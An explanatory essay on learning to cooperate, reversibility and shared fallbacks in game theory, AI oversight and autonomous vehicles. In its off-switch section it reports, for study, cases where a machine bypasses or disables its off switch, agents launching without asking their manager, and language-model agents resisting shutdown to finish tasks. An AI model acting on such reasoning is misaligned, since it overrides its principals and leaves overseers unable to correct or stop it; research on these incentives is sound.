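*Fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, is open-ended but not flexible. A player using it counts how often his partner has taken each action and plays the best reply to those proportions. Suppose Bob does this in the game above, with the payoffs shared between them, and Alice has played a1 for 1,000 rounds and now wants to find out what a2 is worth. Bob keeps playing b1 until he has seen a2 more often than a1, which takes more than 1,000 rounds of a2. If Alice tries a2 for only 500 rounds, she earns nothing and concludes that it is worthless, although its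 long-run value is 2. After a million rounds of a1, she would have to try a2 for over a million.

Bob is learning about her in a sensible way, not punishing her, but his long memory makes him slow to notice that she has changed. Loftin and Oliehoek regard flexibility as too strong an assumption because it rules out many natural ways for a partner to learn, like Bob's.

### The impossibility theorem

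Loftin and Oliehoek then prove that open-endedness is too weak. Their theorem says that for any number of actions N of at least 3, there is an N-by-N game in which no learning algorithm is safe. Whatever algorithm Alice uses, there is an open-ended Bob against whom

adaptive regret ≥ ½ · [(N − 2)/N − d]²,

where payoffs run from 0 to 1 and d is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, the bound approaches ½ · 0.8² = 0.32 as d tends to zero. With very many actions it approaches 1/2.

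In the game, Alice and Bob each pick one of N actions, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Bob knows Alice's algorithm, and his behavior depends on whether she ever settles on one action.

Suppose first that Alice never stops exploring. Each time she takes up an action, Bob plays at random for long enough that she will almost certainly have moved on, and starts matching her only if she is still playing the same action after that. She almost never is, so she sees only random play and matches him one time in ten. If she changes her algorithm to explore each action for longer, the Bob built to face the new algorithm waits longer too. He also makes his predictions more cautious each time she switches, so that the total chance of her ever outlasting him stays below d. Yet this Bob is open-ended, because at any moment Alice could pick any action, stick to it, and earn 1 in every round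 from some point onwards. Since she never does, her regret is about 0.9.

An algorithm that eventually settles on one action has a different weakness. Bob plays at random until the algorithm has almost certainly settled. After that, he matches only the action it was least likely to settle on, and only when it played that action in the previous round. With ten actions, the chance that it settled on that one is at most one in ten, so its regret is at least about 0.8.

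Alice can also toss a coin at the start to decide whether she will ever settle. Bob then has to prepare for one case or the other, which weakens what he can guarantee and lowers the bound to 0.32.

The proof assumes that Bob has read Alice's program and arranges his forgiveness so that it doesn't help her, which few real partners would do. For some algorithms that may or may not stop exploring, Bob's calculation might never finish, so the theorem has to allow strategies that no computer could run. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable learner could succeed against every computable open-ended partner. However, when Alice never stops exploring, as with the strategic experts algorithm, Bob's strategy is computable.

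The result also implies that requiring others to *eventually* take the agent back helps a learner very little unless designers include a time limit. Against the Bob who keeps raising the required commitment, Alice can always return to full cooperation, and would be certain to do so if she persisted. Undiscounted reachability would therefore give that return a perfect score. Alice still fails because she doesn't know how long she has to persist.

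### Assuming that partners forget

One reply is to restrict the kinds of partner the learner faces. If an opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last m actions, Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds. Earlier actions affect the first m rounds of the batch, and the rest show how the opponent responds to someone who always acts that way. For a choice among a fixed set of actions, policy regret over T rounds then grows like T^(2/3). Leaving constants aside, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, or an average of about 0.01 per round. Arora and colleagues compare their assumption of limited memory to Ryabko and Hutter's requirement of rapid recovery.

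Later work extends this to games with changing states. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that limited memory and a stable way of responding aren't enough when the learner has a very large set of strategies. It then assumes that the opponent responds similarly to similar strategies, and gets regret that grows like √T. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gets the same rate when the learner can't see the full state, and extends the method to opponents whose memory never ends but fades geometrically. Both results exclude an opponent who turns hostile over the slightest change in the learner's conduct.

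An agent with a short memory can still make the effects of a first move permanent. Liu and colleagues describe an opponent that remembers only the previous round. In the second round it reacts to the learner's first move, and from the third round onwards it copies its own last move, so its first reaction lasts forever. Because it chooses that reaction with the learner's strategy in mind, the learner's expected gain is at most 2.5 per round, when a better opening would have secured at least 3. Similarly, a forgetful gatekeeper could keep a gate chained forever by chaining it every evening because he found it chained that morning.

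To exclude such cases, Liu and colleagues limit how much the distant past can matter by any route. Fix what happened in the last L rounds and change everything before them in any way at all. The probability of each of the opponent's actions may then change only by a factor between

1 − γ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)),

for some constant γ below 1. If γ is 0.9, anything more than fifty rounds old can change a probability by less than half a per cent. Setting L to zero shows how much this assumes. Even the worst possible history can't reduce the chance that the gatekeeper opens to less than a tenth of what it would be after the best one. A partner who is certain to cooperate until the first offence and certain not to afterwards violates the condition for every γ.

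Two conditions are provably necessary: the opponent's recall must be limited in some way, and the strategies used for comparison must also have imperfect recall and change only slowly. Even then the computation is difficult. One algorithm relies on a subroutine for solving hard optimization problems, another uses a simplified regret that considers one change of strategy at a time, and a third requires opponents who change slowly. In a stag hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after a stag but each can safely catch a hare alone, learners using the simplified regret settled on the stag more often.

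This reply doesn't cover the partners a cautious designer has most reason to worry about, those with long memories or written records. For example, a company that keeps a file on each customer doesn't forget at a geometric rate.

### Not charging for early mistakes

Another reply is to change the measure. Loftin and Oliehoek define *open-ended regret*, which compares Alice's result with what a fixed strategy could secure after the worst possible start. In the game with two grim-trigger Bobs, the worst start leaves her with 1 per round, so she has no regret if she guesses wrong and earns 1.

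The theorem's bound still applies under the new measure. The Bobs in the proof are open-ended, so a bad start doesn't lower the long-run value of any fixed strategy, and the new measure gives the same regret as the old one.

Ryabko and Hutter get a positive result from a similar standard. For environments where mistakes can do permanent harm, they define the *worst-case value* as the average reward the agent can still get after any finite run of actions, however bad. If the agent can return to that level quickly, a single policy can earn at least that much in every environment on a list. The agent is then sure to recover from temporary setbacks, though it may have caused permanent ones.

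This measure is too weak as a safety standard. An agent can permanently lose the gatekeeper's goodwill on its first evening and still get a perfect score if it then does as well as it can outside. The measure is useful for judging whether the agent learned well after its mistake, but a reversibility requirement is supposed to prevent that mistake.

### Assuming that partners adapt for a reason

Loftin and Oliehoek prefer to assume that Bob adapts to Alice only when he has something to gain. In one version, he chooses, from the best replies to his beliefs about her, the one that needs the simplest program. If he is sure that she will always play a1, always playing b1 does as well as the grim trigger and is simpler, so he has no reason to threaten her. If he thinks she is equally likely to play a1 or a2, a more complicated strategy that adapts to her can be worthwhile. They propose this as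 a direction for research and don't prove that Alice could learn to cooperate with such a Bob.

An opponent's self-interest helps in some cases. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where low external regret and low policy regret are incompatible. A player earns 1/2 for repeating the action it took in the last two rounds, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and 0 whenever its previous two actions differed. Repeating one action forever is best, but external regret counts each of those rounds as a missed chance to earn 1. The paper then shows that the conflict disappears when both players pursue their own payoffs with learning algorithms that keep external regret low and barely react to the last few moves. Liu and colleagues object that this restricts how far opponents can adapt, and it certainly excludes opponents who retaliate immediately.

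Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, extend the idea of rational partners to a whole population in a mathematical model. They assume that, against any partner, each member does nearly as well as the best fixed action would have done, which rules out endless punishment that also harms the punisher. They also assume that any two members cooperate well with each other. A newcomer can still fail, because the members may recognise each other by an arbitrary handshake, a sequence of opening moves that reveals what each of them wants. If she gets the handshake wrong, she may never find out what her partner wants or learn to cooperate with him.

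Their remedy is for the newcomer to study records of members playing each other before she takes part. She imitates the members for long enough to get through the handshake and learn what her partner wants, then commits to a strategy that gives him an incentive to keep cooperating. This takes far less data than learning to imitate a member for the whole game, but the amount still grows exponentially with the number of rounds she has to imitate. If each player has ten actions and the handshake lasts three rounds, there are a million possible openings, and in the worst case she must have seen about 900,000 of them to keep her chance of failure to 10 per cent.

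Before going near the gate, a traveller could likewise sit in the square for a few evenings and see who tips the gatekeeper. Watching offends no one, so he can learn something without risking his way home. But the records in the 2024 model also list what each player privately wanted, which a bystander can't see.

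## Why another agent would help, and what commitment costs

The traveller can learn what the gatekeeper usually does by watching from the square. But he can't tell whether the gatekeeper will get up on a night when opening the gate is a real nuisance, because that depends on what the gatekeeper gains by helping him.

### What a refusal costs the helper

Suppose opening the gate tonight costs the gatekeeper c, while his dealings with the traveller are worth b to him in every later period. If he refuses, the traveller never deals with him again. The gatekeeper gives each later period less weight, by a discount factor d, because he is impatient or because the relationship might end anyway. A refusal then costs him

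db + d²b + d³b + … = db / (1 − d),

and he opens the gate only if c is no larger than that. Let b be 1 and c be 5. At d = 0.9 the limit is 9, so he opens. At d = 0.8 it is 4, so he refuses. If the risk of an ending is his only reason to discount, this is the difference between a one-in-ten and a one-in-five chance, each period, that the two of them part ways. The traveller might not notice such a change until he is outside.

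The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for their economics prize, lists infrequent contact among the other things that weaken cooperation. If the traveller and the gatekeeper deal with each other only every second period, the limit at d = 0.9 drops from 9 to about 4.3, and the gatekeeper stays in bed. Slow detection has a similar effect. If b is his wage, and his employer learns of a refusal too late to stop the wage before the seventh period from now, refusing costs him about 4.8b, which is also too little to get him up.

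Even when the condition holds, it shows only that helping can be worthwhile. Aumann proved a general version of the folk theorem, which says that in an endlessly repeated game between patient players, any average result can be stable if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on him. These results include both a gatekeeper who always helps and one who never does. The traveller's threat to break off relations also has to be believable. If there is no other gate, carrying it out would hurt the traveller most, and the gatekeeper probably knows that.

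### The last favour

A known final period makes things worse, because on the last night the gatekeeper has no future pay to lose and so refuses to help. With d at 0.9, a gatekeeper who earns a wage of 1 per period needs at least eight more periods of pay before a favour costing 5 is worth it. If b comes from the traveller's tips instead, the arrangement can unravel. The traveller has no reason to tip during the final periods, since he won't get any help in them. The gatekeeper then expects fewer tips and stops helping earlier, so the traveller stops tipping earlier, and so on back to the first night.

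People don't usually behave like that, and the theory has some explanations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 1982 proof by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson that a little doubt about the other player's payoffs can sustain cooperation in a long prisoner's dilemma until the last couple of rounds, when conflict breaks out. Neyman showed in 1999 that cooperation can also survive if the players don't share knowledge of the end date. Neither result offers much reassurance to someone planning a retreat, because a retreat is often the last dealing between the parties. For example, a customer who requests a refund while closing her account is asking for a favour in the final round.

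### Charging for the way home

The gatekeeper can also open the gate and charge for it. Say the trip to town is worth 12 to the traveller, a night outside would cost him 20, and opening the gate still costs the gatekeeper 5. Before leaving, the traveller would agree to pay at most 12 for his return, but once outside he would pay up to 20. Economists call it a *hold-up problem* when one side commits itself and the other then demands better terms. If the traveller expects a toll above 12, he stays at home, and the two of them lose a joint gain of 12 − 5 = 7.

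Any toll between 5 and 20 is better for both than a night of stalemate. Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that whoever can bind himself first often decides the price. His example is a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A gatekeeper could likewise point to orders from the owner, or say that if he lowered the toll for the traveller he'd have to lower it for everyone.

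Having little money can also help an agent bargain for its way back. A traveller who carries only six coins can't pay a toll of 19, and if the gatekeeper knows this he may settle for six. But if the gatekeeper has already bound himself to accept no less than ten, the traveller spends the night outside. Limiting what one can pay is therefore a bad way to protect a fallback, though it's reasonable when haggling over a house. A publicly known rule that an agent must get home whatever the toll has the opposite defect, because every gatekeeper can use it to decide how much to ask.

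### Shutdown as a return

AI safety researchers study a case in which a supervisor wants to return to her home state, "machine off", but can do so only if the machine leaves its off switch alone. The promise of future dealings gives the machine little incentive to cooperate. There will be no future dealings if she switches it off for good, so it needs some other reason to permit the shutdown.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a machine's uncertainty about what people want can give it a reason to cooperate. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, for a value of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but only she knows U.

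Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one. In general, waiting for a rational human is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the robot could get by deciding alone. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is option value again, except that the human does the learning and choosing.

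Waiting is worth less if the human makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. Acting without asking is worth 2, so the robot should do that once e exceeds 0.4. The kind of mistake also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each of those two cases. If the human approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as ignoring her.

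A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, and waits only if the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer him an off switch. But a robot can also lose its reason to wait because it models the human badly. If it treats the human's decision as a random event like lightning, unconnected with U, it never does better by waiting than by choosing for itself. Modelling the gatekeeper as a die was the same mistake, and it made the traveller's return look too safe.

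Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. They also note that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, learn U there, and then decide. The robot's incentive to defer therefore depends on how much more the human knows, and I expect a more capable machine to need her less.

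### Private information and company

In a more realistic game, the machine also knows things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

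| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human says no on the old system and yes on the new one, for an average of 1. They do better, averaging 7/4, if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code immediately, because old code can at worst fail harmlessly. So even a perfectly helpful assistant with a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking her.

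Telling the human more can make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant from Garber and colleagues, the best assistant always asks when she knows only the first digit of her version number. Once she knows the full number, the best assistant asks about only one of the two kinds of code. Letting the assistant send more messages can also make it ask less, although an assistant that can report everything it sees can safely leave every decision to her. These results assume that both sides want the same thing. A designer who doubts that could still require the assistant to ask every time, which lowers the payoff by 3/4 in the file example.

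*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee, and both have to learn when oversight is worthwhile.

Adding a second agent can stop agents from deferring, even when each would defer alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives an example in which a marketing manager oversees two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the profit is 40 per cent of what the first would earn alone plus 60 per cent of what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, and the manager sometimes errs. With the other campaign cancelled, either agent would rather ask the manager, because it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from going ahead without asking. The table shows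 what agents 1 and 2 expect, in that order, when both campaigns are possible.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents ask, agent 1 would do slightly better by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, and neither gains by switching back to asking. An agent that asks gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which the asking agent expects to lose money. Launching prevents this. The agents share the same actual profit and disagree only about what it will be.

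Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents who defer alone also defer together, however many there are, when the values of their actions add up. Otherwise, an agent has to consider what its action adds when combined with the others'. Under their standard settings, an agent asks when it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 would ask, but if acting alongside another agent adds 0.15, it expects 0.55 and acts.

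An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues includes a milder case, in which two nations' systems face a cyber threat. Each gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting is stable as long as each expects the other to wait, so some reassurance might be enough. Reassurance wouldn't be enough in the advertising example, because agent 1 would rather launch even if it were sure agent 2 would ask.

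Better supervisors don't always help either. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) found that two agents unsure whether their interests conflict can become less willing to accept supervision as the human becomes more rational, though both still deferred in some settings. All these results concern idealized agents, but Agrawal and colleagues also cite experiments in which language-model agents resisted shutdown to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow it.

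### When an open exit costs too much

A reversibility rule requires an agent to keep its options open, but having an extra option can also prevent a return. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would happily promise not to, but nobody can hold him to it, so having that option keeps him captive. Schelling's grim suggestion is that the prisoner commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

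The same thing happens in ordinary business. Suppose a baker in town could spend 3 on a second oven and take the traveller on as a partner. She gets 5 back if he stays and nothing if he leaves. He gains 4 by staying, or 6 by learning her recipes and going home. If he is free to leave, he will, and she can see that, so she doesn't build the oven and both get 0. If he can't leave, she nets 5 − 3 = 2 and he gets 4, so he is 4 better off than if he were free to go home.

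Schelling notes that corporations' legal privileges include being sued, and explains that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A reversibility rule without exceptions would take that power away. Still, not every commitment is wise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that two sides can both come to harm if they make irreversible and incompatible commitments.

The traveller can still return if the baker releases him from his promise. His return has become a dependent return, with her as the helper, so she can hold him up by demanding something in exchange for his release. If news from home makes leaving worth 20 to him, he gains 16 by going, and she could demand nearly all of that gain even though she loses only 5 when he leaves.

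An exit fee agreed in advance avoids this. Any fee above 2 makes the other party stay in the ordinary case. At a fee of 5, the baker does equally well whether the other party stays or goes, and the other party leaves only if leaving is worth more than 9 to him, which is what his staying is worth to the two of them together. This seems to me the best of the replies when money is at stake. It fails if he can't pay, a problem that deposits address. It also works badly for an agent that wants to stop because it is hurting a third party, since the agent gains nothing by stopping and still owes the fee. Someone else should probably pay in that case.

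Notice periods suit cases where the traveller can wait to leave, not emergencies such as a fire at the bakery. If the oven earns the baker her 5 evenly over ten months, six months' notice gets her 3 back even if the traveller gives notice on the first day. She can plan around that, and he keeps his way home.

The two might agree that the traveller may leave at once, without paying, but only in an emergency. If he leaves with probability q, the baker expects to gain 5(1 − q) − 3, so she still builds the oven as long as q is below 40 per cent. Deciding what counts as an emergency is difficult. Schelling warns that visible loopholes weaken a commitment, and that the parties may have to write a bargain in terms of something they can both observe. A fire alarm would qualify, but the traveller's own opinion that he ought to leave would not, nor would an AI agent's report that it had become worried.

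A commitment can also be made in small steps. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays, each may be tempted to cheat. Schelling suggests they pay in alternating small amounts, so that neither risks more than one instalment. This leaves them freer to back out than the other arrangements do, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that it may explain why disarmament is so gradual. Later work partly supports Schelling. It finds that taking turns can raise contributions a good deal, but that they reach the ideal level only under strong assumptions, such as players who don't discount the future at all. If the players know which instalment is last, the problem of the last favour returns. Small steps are also less suitable for something that is useless until it is finished, such as an oven.

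### Whose way back counts

When the traveller abandons the baker, he gets the highest reachability score because he can return fully to where he started, but she is left with an oven she can't use. A rule based only on the agent's own way back will permit a retreat even when all the harm falls on someone else.

Giving everyone affected a veto would go too far the other way, because people could trap an agent just by coming to depend on it. It would be odd to make the traveller stay if the baker built her oven on a hunch and never mentioned it. But if he talked her into it, or watched her build it and said nothing, he owes her notice or compensation. I think that is roughly the right distinction, though it leaves hard cases, such as a service that thousands of people use without ever speaking to its owner.

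Off switches raise the same question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of "off" at 0 in every situation, while Garber and colleagues let it depend on the situation, as it plainly does. Switching off the toddler's car in the driveway does almost no harm, but doing it on a motorway returns the supervisor to her home state while leaving the toddler stranded in traffic. She would do better to define home as "parked somewhere safe, with an adult there", which the car can't achieve alone.

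## Fallbacks that several agents must carry out together

A car that makes an emergency stop on a busy road is safe only if the car behind it stops too. Many fallbacks in robotics and transport likewise require several agents to act at about the same moment, and an agent that does its own part perfectly can still crash because another agent did something different.

### Shielding a learned policy

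A policy that a robot has learned by trial and error may work well most of the time but crash now and then. *Shielding* lets a designer use such a policy anyway by adding a *backup policy*, usually something crude such as braking hard, and a program called a shield. Before each move, the shield checks whether the backup policy could still bring the robot to a stable state afterwards. If so, the learned policy makes the move. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. The reset policy that Eysenbach and colleagues trained worked on a similar principle, but their check used a learned estimate, while a shield is supposed to provide a guarantee.

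*MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extended shielding to teams of robots. In its main example, each robot has to drive to its own goal without hitting obstacles or other robots. A state is *stable* if every robot is at rest and none is too close to anything. The backup policy brakes each robot as hard as possible and then keeps it still.

The shield allows any *recoverable* state, meaning one from which the backup policy reaches a stable state without a collision. If it allowed only stable states, the robots could never move. Working out in advance which states are recoverable quickly becomes impractical, because a state includes the position and speed of every robot. Zhang and colleagues therefore check only the state the robots are about to enter. Their program simulates braking from that state for up to 120 steps and checks whether the robots stop safely.

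### Braking one at a time

In a team, a state can be recoverable for some robots and not for others. It is recoverable for robot i if robot i comes safely to rest when *every* robot follows its backup policy. The state as a whole is recoverable if it is recoverable for each robot. Even recoverability for a single robot assumes that all the others brake.

The simplest shield for a team treats it as one large machine, so if a single robot is about to get into trouble, they all brake. This is safe but wasteful. The least disruptive choice would be the combination in which as many robots as possible keep following their learned policies, but ten robots have 1,024 combinations to search. Zhang and colleagues use a shortcut:

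1. Simulate one step in which every robot follows its learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, simulate everyone braking, and list the robots that would not stop safely.
3. If the list is empty, carry out the step.
4. Otherwise, switch the listed robots to braking for this step and go back to the simulation.
5. If a round switches nobody new and some robot is still in trouble, make all of them brake.

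Ten robots never need more than eleven of these checks.

The program has to repeat the check because one robot's braking can endanger another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three robots, the middle one heading for an obstacle. The program makes the middle robot brake, but the robot on the right would then run into it, so in the next round the program makes that robot brake as well. The left-hand robot isn't blocking any other robot and keeps moving, whereas the simpler shield would have stopped it too.

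A team that starts from a stable state provably never has a collision. If the present state is recoverable and all the robots brake for one step, they move further along a path already known to end safely, so the new state is recoverable too. The program can therefore always approve braking every robot. Since it approves only steps that lead to recoverable states, the same argument applies at every later step.

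The proof holds only if the simulation matches reality. Nothing may depend on chance, the model of how the robots move must be correct, and the program must have the location of everything. Every robot must also carry out the central program's commands.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulation with three or four robots and three or four obstacles, over 500 runs of each combination. Although the learned policy had been penalized for collisions during training, with four robots and four obstacles a robot finished a run without a collision less than half the time. With either shield, no robot collided. The robots reached their goals far more often when the shield switched them individually, often by a factor of about ten. With three robots, they did nearly as well as with no shield. With four, they did substantially worse, probably because they got in each other's way more often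 and had to brake.

### A robot that keeps going

Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when a robot fails to follow a command. Suppose two robots are driving in line at 2 metres per second, half a metre apart. Each can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs one metre to stop. If they brake together, they stop still half a metre apart, so the shield classifies the state as recoverable. Now suppose the front robot nears an obstacle and the program sends both a command to brake, but the rear robot's radio has failed. The rear robot keeps going and hits the front one about 0.7 seconds after the front one starts braking.

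The shield's check correctly showed that the two robots together were a returning coalition, but it did not show that either could get to safety without the other. The gate with two locks also required cooperation, since both keepers had to turn their keys.

Designing the shield to plan for one robot that never brakes would make the rear robot safer if the front one misbehaved. It can't do much for the front robot, because no gap is large enough to protect a stationary robot from one behind it that never stops. The designer therefore has to assume something about the robot behind, and it is useful to find the weakest assumption that still protects the front robot.

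### Giving each car its own backup

A central program is reasonable for a warehouse with one owner, but on a public road nobody can order all the cars to brake. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the central program with a protocol that each car follows using information about nearby cars.

Every car's backup action is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. It may do this at any time, without asking, and will not be at fault if there is a collision. In return, it may do something else only if the move causes no collision and leaves every car, including itself, able to brake safely afterwards. A car that wants to pull into a gap must therefore consider whether the car behind the gap could still stop.

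Cars further ahead choose their moves first, and those behind respond. If two cars' intentions conflict because one wants to change lanes, the car that has gone longest without making progress wins, and identification numbers break ties. A car that receives a lane-change request and loses has to brake. A car must not make the request if its lane change would leave the other unable to stop in time.

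Cai and colleagues prove that if every car starts with a safe backup and follows the protocol, no two cars ever collide. The proof also assumes that messages arrive without errors and that every junction has traffic lights, and it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. A braking car still needs the car behind to brake too, but the protocol ensures that the car behind has already left enough room to do so, and neither car has to wait for instructions from a central controller.

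A protocol under which no car ever moved would be safe, so Cai and colleagues also prove that every car eventually arrives, but only when traffic is sparse. In denser traffic, the cars in a loop of streets can all end up waiting for the car in front. If the smallest loop has M squares outside the junctions, the proof covers fewer than M − 1 cars in the whole network. For a smallest loop of 20 such squares, that means at most 18 cars.

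That limit is very cautious. 300 simulated runs on three maps had no collisions, and no deadlocks even with more cars than the proof allows. After 250 steps, 77 per cent of cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, but only 36 and 43 per cent on two city grids. New cars kept appearing throughout, so some had little time to reach their destinations.

### The distance to the car ahead

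Self-driving cars also have to share the road with people who don't know the protocol. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a set of rules for this situation, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident, provided that other drivers stay within certain limits. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on every side, can't stop one of them from swerving into it. A car can only be sure of avoiding that position by staying parked. RSS is modelled on the legal duty of care, which expects drivers to prepare for other people's reasonable mistakes but not for everything they could physically do.

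For a car following another in the same lane, the rule is a minimum distance. Write v for the speed of the rear car and u for the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time t to respond and might accelerate at rate a in the meantime. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The safe distance is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it starts to brake, and the third is how far it travels while braking. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which the rear car can count as extra room.

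Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes one second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s². The safe distance is then

20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has one second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed.

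Now suppose the car ahead has better brakes than expected and slows at 10 m/s². It stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the rear car needed a gap of 61.5 metres and is 5 metres short. If the rear car accelerates as much as the rule allows and then brakes as gently as it allows, it hits the stationary car at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h, even though its driver followed the rule exactly.

The rear car could avoid this assumption by treating the car ahead as if it might stop dead, which increases the distance by 25 metres to 81.5 metres. Stopping safely would then be close to a unilateral return, since the rear car could avoid a collision however hard the car ahead braked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally, although the extra distance seems worthwhile for the added safety. They want regulators to set the figures, so that everyone knows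 which assumptions a driver is entitled to make.

A car can apply RSS to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest of the resulting limits. This works only because the duties in RSS were chosen carefully. If a front car also had a duty to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, a car with a slow vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Resolving this conflict would require planning for all the cars together, as a central shield does.

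The formula also shows the benefit of central control. If two cars have the same speed and brakes and respond instantly, the safe distance is zero. This is why Zhang and colleagues' shield can let robots drive so close together. RSS requires much longer gaps, but the driver in front only has to avoid braking unusually hard and doesn't have to send messages or cooperate in any other way.

### Cooperating with a plan B

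A car can also rely on cooperation in its main plan without relying on it for safety. *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann and Stiller, 2017) considers two cars approaching a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. One car's program searches for a pair of trajectories that suits both cars, assuming the other driver will also adapt. The car follows its own trajectory only if it has a "plan B" in case the other driver does something else.

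If the plan is for the other car to go first, that car can cause a collision only by slowing down, so the program checks that its own car could stop before the narrow stretch. If its own car goes first, the danger is that the other speeds up, so the program checks that its own car could either get through sooner or stop in time. The program accepts an uncomfortable fallback, since it will rarely need one, and brakes hard if it can't find any plan with a safe fallback.

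The demands on a plan B depend on who has priority. When the car has to give way, Naumann and Stiller require the plan to avoid a collision whatever the other driver does. When the car has right of way, or when the rules are unclear, the plan may assume that others obey the traffic rules. They tested the method only in simulation, at a narrowing and at a T-junction, but the principle is good. If the other driver refuses to cooperate, the car usually loses a few seconds.

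Designers disagree about how badly the other driver might behave. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) puts several definitions of an unsafe state into a common mathematical form, which makes their assumptions easy to compare.

| Definition | What the other car might do |
|---|---|
| Worst-case game | Anything physically possible, including trying to crash |
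| Safety Force Field | Any of a set of manoeuvres that bring it to a stop |
| RSS | Brake at a fixed rate |
| Contingency safety | Continue with its presumed motion, such as staying in lane at the same speed |
| Constant motion | Keep exactly the same speed and steering |

Leung and colleagues argue that the best choice should depend on context and on who is responsible for avoiding the collision, and that researchers could learn both from driving data. They contrast driving with shipping and aviation, which have agreed rules for avoiding collisions. Aviation's rules were less settled in 2002.

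### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing routes near Lake Constance, both at about 36,000 feet. They collided above the German town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on the two planes died.

Both aircraft had a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which uses radio signals to calculate how soon another aircraft will come too close. At that height, it gives a warning about 48 seconds ahead, and at about 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an order to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate these orders so that one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS is a joint fallback for when air traffic control has failed to keep the aircraft apart.

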